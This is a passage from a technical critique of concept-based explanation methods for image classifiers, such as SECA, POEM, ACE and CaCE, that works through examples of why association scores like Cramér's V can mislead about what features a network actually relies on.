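With 300 images and two classes, this is 1/299, which corresponds to a V of about 0.06. With 100 images and ten classes, it is 9/99, which corresponds to a V of about 0.30. In the second case, an irrelevant feature could easily score above SECA's cut-off.

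In 2013, the statistician Wicher Bergsma published a correction that subtracts this average from χ²/n, replaces any negative result with zero, and slightly adjusts the number of rows and columns in the formula. V for the cactus barely changes, staying at 0.63, but the correction would bring V close to zero for most irrelevant features in a small ten-class sample. The formula that Soilis gives for SECA doesn't include this correction.

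The bias matters little in SECA's own experiments, which had two or three classes and mostly 300 images, but it matters more for tasks with more classes. With ten classes and 300 images, a feature needs a chi-square of about 16.9 to pass the significance test. That corresponds to a V of 0.24, so the 0.2 cut-off would remove none of the features that pass. About one in twenty irrelevant features would pass by chance, and SECA would report all of those.

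### Planted stamps and pedestrians seen from behind

Nobody knows in advance which features a network has learned, so Balayn and colleagues created cases where they could make a good guess. In some experiments, they planted different text in images of women and men. The fine-tuned networks (existing ones trained further) then classified nearly 99% or more of the test images correctly, so they had very probably learned to use the text. Each experiment used 200 annotated images.

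When images of women carried a date and images of men carried a date and time, "hour" and "minute" had a V of 0.93. "Day" scored only 0.24, as expected, since both sexes had a date. Soilis noticed that the saliency maps for women often highlighted the empty spot where the time would have been. The network had apparently learned to check whether a time was there. Annotators can't name something absent, so SECA adds a "NOT" column for each feature. But "NOT hour" adds no new evidence because it is only the reverse of "hour".

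In another experiment, the pictures of women had white dates and those of men had yellow ones. Yellow scored 0.94 and white 0.83, although both colours separated the sexes equally well. This may be because white also occurs elsewhere in the pictures, such as on clothes. The network may also have relied mostly on whether there was any yellow.

In Soilis's full list for this experiment, "shirt" has a V of 0.62, although the researchers hadn't planted that feature. The SECA paper doesn't list this value, and it uses a cut-off of 0.2 on the assumption that doubtful features score lower. Perhaps the text often lay over the shirt and the map highlighted both, more often for one sex than for the other. Or perhaps the network did use the shirts. Either way, a feature the researchers had no reason to expect scored about three times the cut-off, so a V above 0.2 is weaker evidence of relevance than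 the paper suggests.

One experiment tested a more natural bias, using photographs of men facing the camera and women seen from behind. It compared a network fine-tuned on these pictures with one fine-tuned on the original mix, using 300 annotated images for each. In the original mix, hair length mattered most, with a V of 0.48 for "long" and 0.43 for "short", while "hair" alone wasn't significant. In the selected pictures, "hair" rose to 0.71, and "neck" and "cheek" scored 0.61 and 0.48 for the men.

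The researchers expected this, but it is not a clean test of whether SECA detects a change in the network, because the pictures changed too. Photographs taken from behind show plenty of hair and no cheeks, so any saliency map that highlights people's heads would give "hair" a high V, whichever network it came from. Running the original network on the selected photographs would have separated the effect of changing the network from the effect of changing the pictures.

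### Two networks on the same kind of picture

The tests on fish and vehicles are more informative because they changed only the network, not the task. The original network had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on only tench, great white sharks and lobsters, and expected it to rely more on the background, since the sharks are nearly always photographed in the sea, the tench in an angler's hands and the lobsters on a plate.

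| Feature | V, original network | V, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| lobster claw | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| tench body | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| plate (white plate for the original) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| grass | not listed | 0.58 |
| trees | not listed | 0.47 |

Grass and trees appear only in the second list, and blue water became one of its ten highest features. The change is smaller than the SECA paper claims, though. Balayn and colleagues write that the background features were not relevant for the original network, but their results for that network include water at 0.60 and white plates at 0.31. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the network's existing use of background features.

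For ambulances and moving vans, they again expected a shift towards the background. The original network's highest-scoring features were "stripe" (0.50) and "orange" (0.38). After fine-tuning, the highest were "light" (0.61) and "blue light" (0.53), with "cross" (0.39) and "road" (0.32) further down. Only "road" is part of the background, and the network mostly moved from one sensible sign of an ambulance to another.

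The researchers also compared two network designs, Inception-V3 and VGG16, on the fish. Seven of the ten highest-ranked features were the same for both. The tench's body had a V of 0.86 for Inception-V3 and 0.99 for VGG16, although VGG16 was less accurate (81% compared with 88%). V compares features with predictions, so a network that makes more mistakes can still have a higher V if it makes them consistently.

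According to the SECA paper, Inception-V3 uses shark fins and tench heads and VGG16 does not. The thesis supports a weaker claim, that both features still appear on VGG16's list but rank lower. Grey shark fins ranked ninth for Inception-V3 and nineteenth for VGG16, while tench heads ranked tenth and seventeenth.

### The comparison with ACE

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE, which finds features without annotators. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE. The method works on one class at a time, cutting images of that class into segments at three levels of detail to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It runs each segment through the network and groups segments that produce similar internal values, dropping any that fit no group well. Each remaining group counts as a feature, and the user sees example segments from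 it but no name.

ACE scores each group with TCAV, an earlier method by Kim and colleagues. TCAV represents the feature as a direction in the network's internal values. The score is the share of the class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for the class. A score of 1.0 for "black" and "ambulance" therefore means that a small step towards black would raise the output for "ambulance" in every ambulance image.

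TCAV and ACE are both still in use. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster way to calculate the directions, reports that TCAV gives similar explanations with the new directions, and shows that ACE also works with them. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) warns that using cut-out segments could bias ACE's results.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on 100 ImageNet classes and found its groups easy to recognise. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with groups that people had labelled. Removing the five most important features from the images made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly. SECA's experiments do not test how changing an image affects the network's output.

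In Soilis's experiments, ACE did much worse. Its groups often mixed several objects that had only a colour in common. For the pedestrians, it returned mostly grey and white, with grey for the men and grey roads and pavements for the women. All eight features for the shark had a TCAV score of 1.0, but none was statistically significant (p = 0.066). Soilis reported them only because ACE found nothing else for that class. From these results, the SECA paper concludes that SECA gives a more complete and useful picture of a network.

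Two limitations weaken this conclusion somewhat. Soilis ran ACE with the smallest settings that its designers recommend. The researchers also had to name ACE's patches before they could compare the two methods, so their reading of the patches affected the result. Still, any user of ACE would have to name the patches too, and a mixed group of grey patches is hard to name, which is a real disadvantage of the method.

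The more important reason is that V and TCAV measure different things. The next table shows four features that ACE returned and SECA did not.

| Feature and class | TCAV score | V | Share of this class | Share of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey, men | 1.0 | 0.08 | 68% | 59% |
| grey background, women | 0.99 | 0.08 | 22% | 30% |
| black, ambulances | 1.0 | 0.09 | 83% | 75% |
| tyre, moving vans | 0.15 | 0.02 | 61% | 64% |

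(The thesis gives 80% for grey in men, but the SECA paper's 68% fits the V of 0.08 much better.)

The network had learned 1,000 classes. Black bumpers and tyres may well help it to tell an ambulance from a lobster or a teapot, but they don't help it to tell an ambulance from a van. TCAV therefore gives "black" the highest possible score, while V, which SECA calculated over ambulances and vans only, is close to zero, and both scores can be correct.

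Ghorbani and colleagues report a similar case, in which ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball for the basketball class. Of the 50 training images they checked, 48 contained a jersey. Volleyball players also wear jerseys, so in a comparison between the two sports the jersey could have a V near zero, and a developer who looked only at V would miss it. Soilis suggests that SECA could come closer to what ACE measures by sorting features by their frequency in one class and ignoring the other classes. "Black" would then rank high for ambulances, at 83%, but so would any other feature that most ambulances share with most vans.

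## Combining features and ranking rules

Class typicality normally measures one feature at a time, but a classifier may depend on a combination of features that each look irrelevant on their own. Suppose that in a set of 400 images, 100 contain both a square and a dot, 100 contain only a square, 100 contain only a dot, and 100 contain neither, and the classifier predicts class A when exactly one of the two is present.

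| Square | Dot | Images | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 100 | B |
| yes | no | 100 | A |
| no | yes | 100 | A |
| yes | yes | 100 | B |

The classifier predicts A for half the images with a square and for half of those without one. If the explanation method marks both features wherever they appear, the rule "if square, then A" has a lift of 1 and the square has a Cramér's V of 0. The dot also has a Cramér's V of 0. Yet adding or removing either feature would change the prediction for all 400 images.

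The combination "square and no dot" picks out 100 images, all predicted as A, and has a V of 0.58. The other three combinations also have a V of 0.58. None reaches 1, because each covers only half of a class.

### Planted dates, colours and cities

Balayn and colleagues built two of SECA's test datasets this way, by planting text in photographs of pedestrians.

| Dataset | Text in pictures of women | Text in pictures of men |
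|---|---|---|
| coloured dates | white date, or yellow date with a time | yellow date, or white date with a time |
| dates and cities | date alone, or date with a time and a city | date with a time, or date with a city |

In the first dataset, colour and the presence of a time separate the sexes only in combination. SECA ranked "yellow hour" and "yellow minute" highest, both with a V of 0.60, followed by "white minute" (0.53) and "white hour" (0.52). These values are close to the 0.58 we would expect if all four kinds of text were equally common.

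"Yellow day and yellow year" was also on the list, with a V of 0.37. This is odd because yellow dates appear in pictures of both sexes, and equal numbers would give a V near 0. Perhaps the saliency maps highlighted the date less often when the picture also showed a time.

In the second dataset, the top combinations were "no city and no minute" (0.50), "no city and no hour" (0.49), "city and no hour" (0.46) and "city and hour" (0.45). These are the right combinations, but SECA's published procedure should have had trouble finding them.

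### Pairing features that pass alone

SECA first tests each feature on its own. It adds a NOT column for every feature that passes, then builds AND columns from pairs of those features. In a perfectly balanced either-or case, neither feature passes, so SECA never builds an AND column for the pair.

The coloured dates don't have this problem because "yellow hour" is an object with an attribute, which has its own column from the start. A city and an hour are separate objects, so if the researchers followed their procedure, each must have passed on its own, presumably because its marks were unevenly split between the sexes. With 200 images, a gap of about 14 percentage points is enough to pass, such as 57% of one sex and 43% of the other. SECA also lets users query any combination directly, which would find the pair even if the marks were even, but only for someone who already suspects it.

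POEM's 2023 version has a similar weakness, because Dadvar and colleagues choose which ten features to keep by measuring how informative each one is on its own. The square and the dot carry no information separately, so POEM would discard both before searching for rules if ten other features were even weakly informative.

Pairing also has the opposite problem, because a strong feature raises the score of every pair it belongs to. For ambulances and moving vans, SECA gave "stripe" a V of 0.50. It also listed "window and stripe" (0.50), "stripe and side of the vehicle" (0.46), "stripe and mirror" (0.44) and "stripe and tyre" (0.44). These may all be the same finding. To learn whether the mirror adds anything, we would have to compare the predictions for striped vehicles with and without a mirror mark.

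Some combinations might reverse the association that a feature has on its own. Balayn and colleagues report that stripes without a flashing light are associated with vans, with a V of 0.44, although stripes alone usually indicate an ambulance. It would be worth confirming the direction of the association from class support before treating this as a real reversal.

### Apriori and decision trees

For larger combinations, SECA uses the Apriori algorithm. Adding a condition to a rule never increases its support, because every image with a square and a dot, for example, also has a square. Apriori therefore counts single features first and drops those below the minimum support. It then counts only pairs whose members both survived, then only triples whose pairs all survived, and so on. This saves a lot of computation, because 78 features have 76,076 possible triples.

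Apriori selects features by frequency rather than association, so it keeps the square and the dot. But SECA runs it on the original columns, without the NOT columns, so it can find "if square and dot, then B" but not "if square and no dot, then A".

A high minimum support also removes long rules first, so SECA found its three-part tench rule only with a threshold below 0.2. Lowering the threshold brings in useful rules like this one along with many that add little. For women photographed from behind, the rule with the highest lift was "long, grey and black", but the two extra conditions added very little to "long" alone. Both rules had a lift between 1.6 and 1.8 out of a possible 2.

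A decision tree splits the images on the feature that best separates the predicted classes, then splits each part again. Every path from the top to a final group is a rule. In the either-or case, splitting first on the square or the dot gains nothing, so the tree may start with an irrelevant feature. If it does split on the square first, splitting on the dot next separates the classes perfectly.

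SECA's tree for women and men included a path with five conditions: no "long", "ear", "background", "black" or "road". Of the 300 images, 25 met these conditions, and the classifier predicted "male" for 24 of them (96%). The 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 80% to 99%, and even this is too optimistic because the algorithm chose the conditions to make the group as uniform as possible.

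Balayn and colleagues conclude that the tree overfits, meaning that it captures chance patterns in the sample, because it has 78 features to choose from and only 300 images. Overfitting gets worse deeper in the tree, where fewer images remain in each branch. Suppose a branch has ten images left, five of each predicted class, and 73 unused features, each unrelated to the prediction and marked at random in about half of all images. There is about an 80% chance that at least one of these features separates the two classes with at most one mistake. The researchers therefore recommend interpreting individual features only in the first few levels, and keeping only rules with high accuracy, taking into account how many images each rule covers.

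### Decision sets, explanation tables and exceptions

POEM, by Dadvar and colleagues, runs three search methods on the same table: decision trees, interpretable decision sets and explanation tables. A decision set balances short rules against high confidence and high support. The rules in an explanation table are chosen to jointly capture as much as possible about how the predictions are distributed, so they tend to describe groups of images with an unexpected mix of predicted classes. These rules can overlap, unlike the paths of a tree.

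Dadvar and colleagues compared the three on their two tasks, averaging over six minimum-support settings. Higher information gain means the rules capture the distribution of predictions better.

| Task and method | Features per rule | Support | Confidence | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rooms, decision tree | 1.52 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1,038 |
| rooms, explanation table | 3.61 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 1,045 |
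| rooms, decision set | 1.88 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 1,044 |
| coffee shops, decision tree | 1.79 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 80 |
| coffee shops, explanation table | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 103 |
| coffee shops, decision set | 2.97 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 82 |

Dadvar and colleagues added the newer methods partly because decision trees have a reputation for producing long rules, but the tree's rules were the shortest on both tasks. For rooms, the three methods were almost equally informative, so there is little reason to prefer the longer rules. For coffee shops and restaurants, the explanation table captured 29% more information than the tree but used more than twice as many features per rule. Both newer methods also become very slow with more than 15 features.

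Another option is to learn exceptions. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, start with a general rule that covers many images of a class and few others. If the rule covers some images of other classes, the algorithm swaps the two groups and learns a rule for the exceptions, repeating this as needed. One setting limits the general rule's ratio of false positives to true positives, and another sets how many training images a rule must cover. The format suits the either-or case, which becomes "A if square, unless dot" and "A if dot, unless square". The researchers report smaller and more accurate rule sets than those of ERIC, an earlier system that uses a tree-like search.

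### Rules that appear by chance

If none of the 78 features in the table for women and men were related to the predictions, about 78 × 0.05 = 4 would still pass SECA's significance test. Testing all 3,003 pairs of features would produce about 150 false findings.

SECA greatly reduces this number by pairing only the features that passed. If 20 pass, they form 190 pairs. The NOT columns give each pair four versions (both features present, both absent, or either one without the other), which makes 760 tests and up to about 38 false findings. Some of the 20 may also have passed by luck, and their pairs will often pass for the same reason.

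With two classes, the cut-off at a V of 0.2 protects against false findings better than the significance test does, but with ten classes it hardly helps. For two classes and 300 images, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square of 12, which an unrelated feature reaches only about once in 1,900 tests. The expected number of false findings drops to 0.04 for the 78 features and 1.6 for all the pairs. For the 78 features, this happens to be close to the result of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 level by the number of tests.

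A more general check is to shuffle the predicted classes among the images and repeat the whole search. Any rules found in the shuffled table are due to chance, so counting them shows how many chance rules to expect in the real table. Alternatively, one can search half of the images and recalculate the scores on the other half. Neither check would catch a feature that the method consistently marks by mistake.

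### The choice of ranking score

A search can return hundreds of rules, so users mostly see the ones at the top. By default, POEM's interface orders them by a composite score that Dadvar and colleagues designed to favour short, confident rules that cover many images:

score = support × confidence / number of features in the rule

The next table applies it to four rules about the invented bird photographs. The method marked a wing in all 400 images and the feeder in only 4. Suppose it marked cactus and sand together in 60 images, and the classifier predicted gila woodpecker for 57 of those.

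| Rule | Support | Confidence | Lift | V | POEM's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| if cactus, then gila woodpecker | 25% | 80% | 2.67 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| if cactus and sand, then gila woodpecker | 15% | 95% | 3.17 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| if feeder, then gila woodpecker | 1% | 100% | 3.33 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| if wing, then another class | 100% | 70% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

The feeder rule ranks first by confidence and lift, and the cactus rule ranks first by V. The wings rule ranks first by support and by POEM's score, even though it carries no information. POEM's score is support times confidence, which equals the support of the whole rule and is large whenever the feature and the class are both common.

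The problem is mostly hidden in POEM's own experiments because the datasets are balanced and the 2023 version would probably drop the wing as uninformative. The problem could still affect a classifier that gives most images the same label.

The composite score also penalizes combinations. Adding a second feature can't increase the share of images that fit the whole rule, and it halves the score, so a two-feature rule can never outrank the same rule with one feature removed. In the either-or case, the useless rule "if square, then A" scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while "if square and no dot, then A", which describes the classifier correctly, scores 0.25 × 1 / 2 = 0.125.

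In the 2023 paper, Dadvar and colleagues rank the rules by support × confidence² / (number of features)². Squaring confidence gives it more weight, although POEM's way of marking features may inflate it. The penalty for length is also steeper. The two either-or rules now score 0.125 and 0.0625, which is still the wrong order. A two-feature rule can outrank its one-feature version only if its confidence is more than four times as high.

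Preferring short rules makes a list easier to read, but it doesn't reliably show whether a second feature matters. The interface could also show how much each added feature changes a rule's confidence. Here, adding the dot's absence raises confidence from 50% to 100%, and adding sand to the cactus rule raises it from 80% to 95%.

### Choosing rules that cover the images

Scoring each rule separately also fills the list with near-duplicates. Every image that fits the rule about cactus and sand also fits the rule about cactus alone. Boutay and colleagues generate one rule per training image, rank the rules by how many images they cover, and work down the list until the chosen rules cover every image. Since they rank only once, a near-duplicate can keep its high position. They report large rule sets even for simple image tasks.

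Greedy set cover picks the rule that covers the most images, sets those images aside, and repeats this on the remaining images. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) apply it in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* to rules they obtain by altering images. For each image with outlined objects, they blur everything except a few objects and check whether the network's output for the predicted class stays at 95% or more of its original value. Their search adds one object at a time and keeps the three most promising sets at each step. A set goes into the explanation if it passes and no smaller set within it does.

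The largest clauses in their explanation of "bedroom" are these:

| Objects that are enough | Share of bedroom images |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall and bed | 25% |
| wall and background | 7% |
| wall and sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall, floor and bed | 3% |

The clause "wall and bed" describes the images in which the bed alone was not enough, although it would be redundant next to "bed" in ordinary logic. Likewise, the clause "wall" means that the visible wall preserved the value in 4% of the bedroom images, not that the network calls every room with a wall a bedroom.

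Vasu and colleagues tested an older convolutional network, VGG-19, and a vision transformer, ViT-B, both with about 90% accuracy. For streets and bedrooms, 20 clauses covered about 85% of the validation images. To handle all classes at once, they also built an ordered list, in which the first clause that fits an image determines its class. It matched the networks' predictions for 74% and 76% of scenes, but only 50% and 53% of images in a dataset of objects and their parts. They divided the 76% by the network's 90% accuracy and concluded that the list explains about 85% of the network's behaviour. If the 76% already measures agreement with the network, as they state, this division overstates the result.

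The other limitation is that the clauses can require an object to be present but not to be absent. In the example with the square and the dot, the explanation of class A would be "square or dot", which also fits the 100 images that contain both, although the classifier predicts B for all of them.

### Ranking rules that experts wrote

FLUENT, the system in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), takes rules from experts instead of searching for them, and picks the one that best fits a single image. The rules can include alternatives and absent features, so the either-or case is easy to write down. In the rules for bees, a bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs, while a hairy-leg bee has both a fuzzy body and dense hair on its hind legs.

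A separate detector for each feature reports whether it is present, and the classifier supplies a predicted class. Both make mistakes, so FLUENT weights their outputs by error rates measured on labelled images. The support for rule r (a different quantity from support elsewhere in rule mining) is

w(r) = P(predicted class | class of r) × Σ Π P(detector's output | actual state) × P(actual state)

The product runs over the features that the rule mentions, and the sum runs over every combination of present and absent features that satisfies the rule. Dividing each rule's w by the total for all rules gives shares that add up to 1.

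Suppose every detector is right 90% of the time and every feature is present in half of all images. For one bee, the detectors find a fuzzy body and no dense leg hair, but the classifier predicts "hairy-leg bee", as it does for 80% of real hairy-leg bees and 10% of bumble bees. The bumble bee rule gets 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.020, and the hairy-leg rule gets 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.018. If no other rule comes close, the shares are 53% and 47%. FLUENT would show the bumble bee rule but leave the classifier's answer as "hairy-leg bee".

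Each feature in a rule multiplies the score by another factor below 1, so this score can also favour shorter rules. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge this and show that a calculation using all the detectors for every rule could rank the rules differently.

One test used 12 pretrained networks and synthetic images with six known rules. The best network recovered the correct rule for 96.7% of the images. Two versions of another network both classified more than 94% of the images correctly, but one recovered the correct rule for 93.7% of them and the other for only 54.0%. Their detectors were right 93.3% and 56.9% of the time, respectively, which probably explains most of the gap. A weak classifier was right on only 39.0% of the images, but the class named by the chosen rule was right on 85.3%.

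On 600 photographs of bees, the chosen rule's class was less accurate than the classifier's own prediction for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. These results may be too favourable, because the researchers estimated the classifier's error rates from images that included every test photograph. They also assigned the same features to every bee in a group without checking what each photograph showed.

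The normalised shares aren't reliable probabilities either. One network's chosen rules had an average share of 0.967 on the bees, but only 85.8% of them were correct. Mirhaji and colleagues also point out that even a correct rule describes the bee in an expert's terms, while the classifier may have recognised it by something else.

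## Why a high score does not show that the model relies on the feature

Rules that come from counting can fit a classifier's predictions without showing what produced them. A classifier relies on a feature if changing only that feature would change its prediction for at least some images. Support, precision and class typicality don't measure this, because they are calculated from images that differ in the feature but usually differ in other ways too.

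The direct way to test reliance is to add, remove or mask the feature in a picture, run the classifier again and record whether the prediction changes.

### A classifier that looks only at the ground

A hypothetical classifier labels a new set of 400 bird photographs. It predicts gila woodpecker whenever the background is sandy and another class otherwise, ignoring the bird, the sky and the plants. Since cacti mostly grow in sandy places, they are common in the photographs it labels gila woodpecker and rare in the others.

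| Background | With a cactus | Without a cactus | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandy | 108 | 12 | gila woodpecker |
| not sandy | 14 | 266 | another class |

Suppose we score the cactus on presence, giving it a 1 wherever it is visible. The confidence of "if cactus, then gila woodpecker" is 108/122 = 89%, compared with a base rate of 30%. The lift is 2.95, the class support is 90%, and Cramér's V is 0.85. Anyone who ranked rules by these scores would put this one near the top. Editing the pictures gives a different result:

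| Edit | Pictures edited | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| remove the cactus | 122 | 0 |
| add a cactus | 278 | 0 |
| remove the sand | 120 | 120 |
| add sand | 280 | 280 |

In practice, nobody would know the classifier's rule in advance, so the zero in the first line would be an estimate. With 122 removals and no changes in output, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.84/(122 + 3.84), or about 3%. That is fairly strong evidence that removing the cactus rarely changes the classifier's output in pictures like these.

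Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, express the difference between the two tables as a formula. Let g(x) be the classifier's output for image x, and let f be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[ g(x) | do(f = 1) ] − E[ g(x) | do(f = 0) ]

E is the average over images. The expression do(f = 1) means adding the feature to every image, and do(f = 0) means removing it from every image. Without the "do", the comparison is between images that already have the feature and images that don't.

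If g is 1 for "gila woodpecker" and 0 otherwise, the ordinary comparison for the cactus is 108/122 − 12/278, a difference of 84 percentage points. The causal effect of the cactus is 30% − 30% = 0, because the classifier predicts gila woodpecker for the same 120 pictures with or without a cactus. The causal effect of the sand is 100 percentage points.

Sand is a confounder, meaning that it influences the predictions and also tends to occur with cacti. If the table has a column for sand, we can find the problem without editing anything. The classifier predicts gila woodpecker for all 120 sandy pictures, 108 with a cactus and 12 without, and for none of the others, so the cactus makes no difference once we hold sand constant.

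But this only works if someone recorded the sand and the two features sometimes occur separately. If every sandy picture had a cactus and no other picture did, the two columns would be identical, and no calculation on the table could show which feature the classifier uses.

Scores based on presence also depend on the classifier only through its predictions. A second classifier that combines plumage, cacti and desert light might make the same 400 predictions. It would then get the same scores as the first, although removing a cactus might change many of its predictions.

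### Does it help to score only what the model used?

SECA and POEM score only features marked as used, rather than every feature present, and this is their main defence against the objection. For this reason, Dadvar and colleagues claim to avoid a "data correlation trap".

If the measurement were perfect, the defence would succeed in the sand example. The saliency map would highlight only the sand, and annotators would write "sand" and never mark the cactus. The defence also helps in many ordinary cases, such as when the network ignores a cactus in a far corner. It can also distinguish two classifiers that make the same predictions, since their saliency maps may differ.

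The defence is weaker when the features touch. A cactus stands in the sand, so a blurred map of the sand around its base will cover part of the plant, and some annotators will name the cactus. The next table shows how different marking errors affect the cactus's scores when the classifier still uses only the sand.

| Cacti that get a mark | Marks among woodpecker predictions | Marks among other predictions | Confidence | V |
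|---|---|---|---|---|
| every visible cactus | 108 | 14 | 89% | 0.85 |
| half of all visible cacti | 54 | 7 | 89% | 0.54 |
| half of those on sand, no others | 54 | 0 | 100% | 0.60 |
| seven of those on sand, no others | 7 | 0 | 100% | 0.20 |

In the third line, the saliency step removes more than half of the false marks but raises the confidence from 89% to 100%. The confidence rises because the maps highlight the ground mainly where it is sandy, so the remaining false marks all fall in pictures with the same predicted class. In the last line, false marks in only seven of the 108 pictures (6%) are enough to reach SECA's cut-off of 0.2. The coats that SECA reported beside planted text may have been marked through the same kind of spillover.

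POEM's outlines should reduce this kind of error, since at least half of a filter's high-importance area must lie on the feature. But each position in a late convolutional layer receives input from a large part of the picture. A filter can therefore respond strongly at the position of the cactus partly because of the sand around it, and the overlap would not reveal this.

The 2022 version of POEM also doesn't check whether a filter's response affects the prediction. In its example, Dadvar and colleagues started with a network trained on 365 kinds of places, replaced its output layer with one for bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, and trained only this new layer, leaving the filters unchanged. None of POEM's three conditions depends on the output layer, so the marks would have been the same with any output layer.

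The rule "if bed, then bedroom" would keep its high confidence even if the output layer ignored the bed filters and recognised most bedrooms by their pillows and curtains. In this experiment, "used" means only that an earlier part of the network had detected a bed. The 2023 version avoids this problem by using gradients.

In SECA, annotators can also add information that the network may not have used. Soilis noticed that the maps for some pedestrians highlighted only part of the hair. The annotators still described the hair as "long" or "short", since they could see all of it in the original picture next to the map. He says he can't tell whether the network is sensitive to hair length or whether the annotators added that detail themselves.

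The combination of long and black hair had a V of 0.47, almost as high as the 0.50 for long hair alone. Balayn and colleagues attribute the strong association between hair and dark colours to the lack of diversity in the photographs, which all came from Hong Kong. If nearly all the long hair in a dataset is black, the combination will score about the same as long hair alone, even if the network ignores colour. Recolouring the hair in the pictures would show whether colour affects the network's output.

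Researchers could test how much the saliency step helps by having annotators name everything visible in the same 300 pictures, then calculating V with and without the restriction to highlighted areas. If the two lists were nearly identical, that would mean the restriction has little effect. Neither the SECA paper nor Soilis's thesis reports this comparison. Balayn and colleagues restrict the annotation partly to save money and partly because whole pictures could introduce irrelevant features. Both reasons are sensible, but without the comparison we don't know how many irrelevant features the restriction keeps out.

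### Why planted features don't settle the matter

Balayn and colleagues also tested SECA on planted text. When they added times to the pictures of men, "hour" had a V of 0.93.

The networks had very probably learned to use the stamps, but the evidence for this is their accuracy, not the scores. According to Soilis, test accuracy was 76.25% on the original pictures and at least 98.98% on each of the four datasets with planted text.

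(The SECA paper describes the check as one of *training* accuracy, which would be weaker evidence because a network can memorise its training images. The test accuracy in the thesis is more convincing.)

The network relies on the planted feature, but the feature is also almost perfectly associated with the network's predictions, so a score that measured only association would be high for it too. The hour was present in every picture of a man and in no picture of a woman. If a network is right 98.98% of the time and its errors are evenly divided between the sexes, the V for the mere presence of an hour is about 1 − 2 × 0.0102 = 0.98. This is higher than the score SECA obtained for the planted feature, and calculating it requires no saliency maps.

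The experiment is a useful test of whether SECA can detect a feature that the network uses. The maps could have missed the stamps, or annotators could have described them too inconsistently for a pattern to emerge, but neither problem was serious enough to hide the bias. The experiment provides little evidence about whether SECA can reject a feature that the network doesn't use.

A better test of rejection would need a feature that is associated with the predictions but ignored by the network. The existing material is almost enough for this. One could run the network trained on the original, unstamped pictures on the stamped ones. If the stamps don't disturb it, its accuracy would stay at about 76%, and the presence of an hour would have a V of roughly 2 × 0.7625 − 1 = 0.53. A method that detects reliance should then give the hour no marks or, at most, a few scattered ones. If SECA reported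 a high typicality for the hour, we would know that it can give a high score to a feature the network ignores.

The researchers could also have tested the assumption directly, since the planting process leaves two versions of every photograph, one with the stamp and one without. Running the network on both and counting the changed predictions would be a clean intervention, because only the stamp differs. It would also have shown which part of the stamp mattered. For instance, in the experiment with white dates for women and yellow dates for men, the network might have relied only on the yellow date. Removing the white date from a woman's picture would then leave the prediction unchanged, while adding a yellow one would reverse it.

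Soilis chose the saliency method partly by the same kind of test, using planted squares and lines that all three candidate methods detected to some extent. In these tests, too, a map scores well for finding a strong signal, but the tests don't measure what it highlights when the network does not use that signal.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for false alarms in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models to rely on an artificial signal, such as a small tag or a blurred background, and trained others without that signal. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model from methods that highlight parts of the input, methods that score named concepts, and methods that rank the training images by influence.

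One of their measures tests whether an explanation reveals a signal that the user already knows about. Another tests whether the explanations for ordinary images look different when the model has learned the signal, which matters because a person who doesn't know about the signal may not have any images that contain it. A third measures false alarms by giving a normal model images with the signal and checking whether its explanations resemble those of the model that relies on the signal.

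The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially for signals like blur that are hard to see as objects. The methods that highlight parts of the input also raised false alarms, suggesting that a model depended on the signal when it did not. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SECA, and averaging over hundreds of annotated images may remove some of the noise in individual maps. But SECA starts from such maps, and it can't correct a false alarm that occurs regularly in one class. Blur would be especially difficult for SECA because annotators draw boxes around things they can name.

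Even when an explanation finds the right feature, it may not show how much the model relies on that feature. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, observed how explanations change as models become more or less biased. They concluded that explanations are a poor way to estimate the degree of bias, can introduce further bias into the analysis and sometimes take a lot of human effort.

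V could have the first of these problems. Suppose cacti appear only with gila woodpeckers, and two classifiers both recognise every woodpecker. If the cacti disappeared, one classifier would fail on 5% of the woodpeckers and the other on 95%. If the maps highlight the cactus in the same pictures for both classifiers, the cactus has the same V for both, but the second classifier is far more dangerous to release.

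### Measuring reliance by changing the picture

The main difficulty with the causal concept effect is producing the edited pictures. For artificial images, the researcher can generate each one twice, with and without the feature. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a generative network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They change the feature during this process, keep the rest of the image as similar as possible and compare the classifier's outputs. In their experiments, this estimated the true effect better than the alternatives they tried, including the ordinary comparison without the "do". The method still requires a generator that can change one feature without changing others that usually occur with it.

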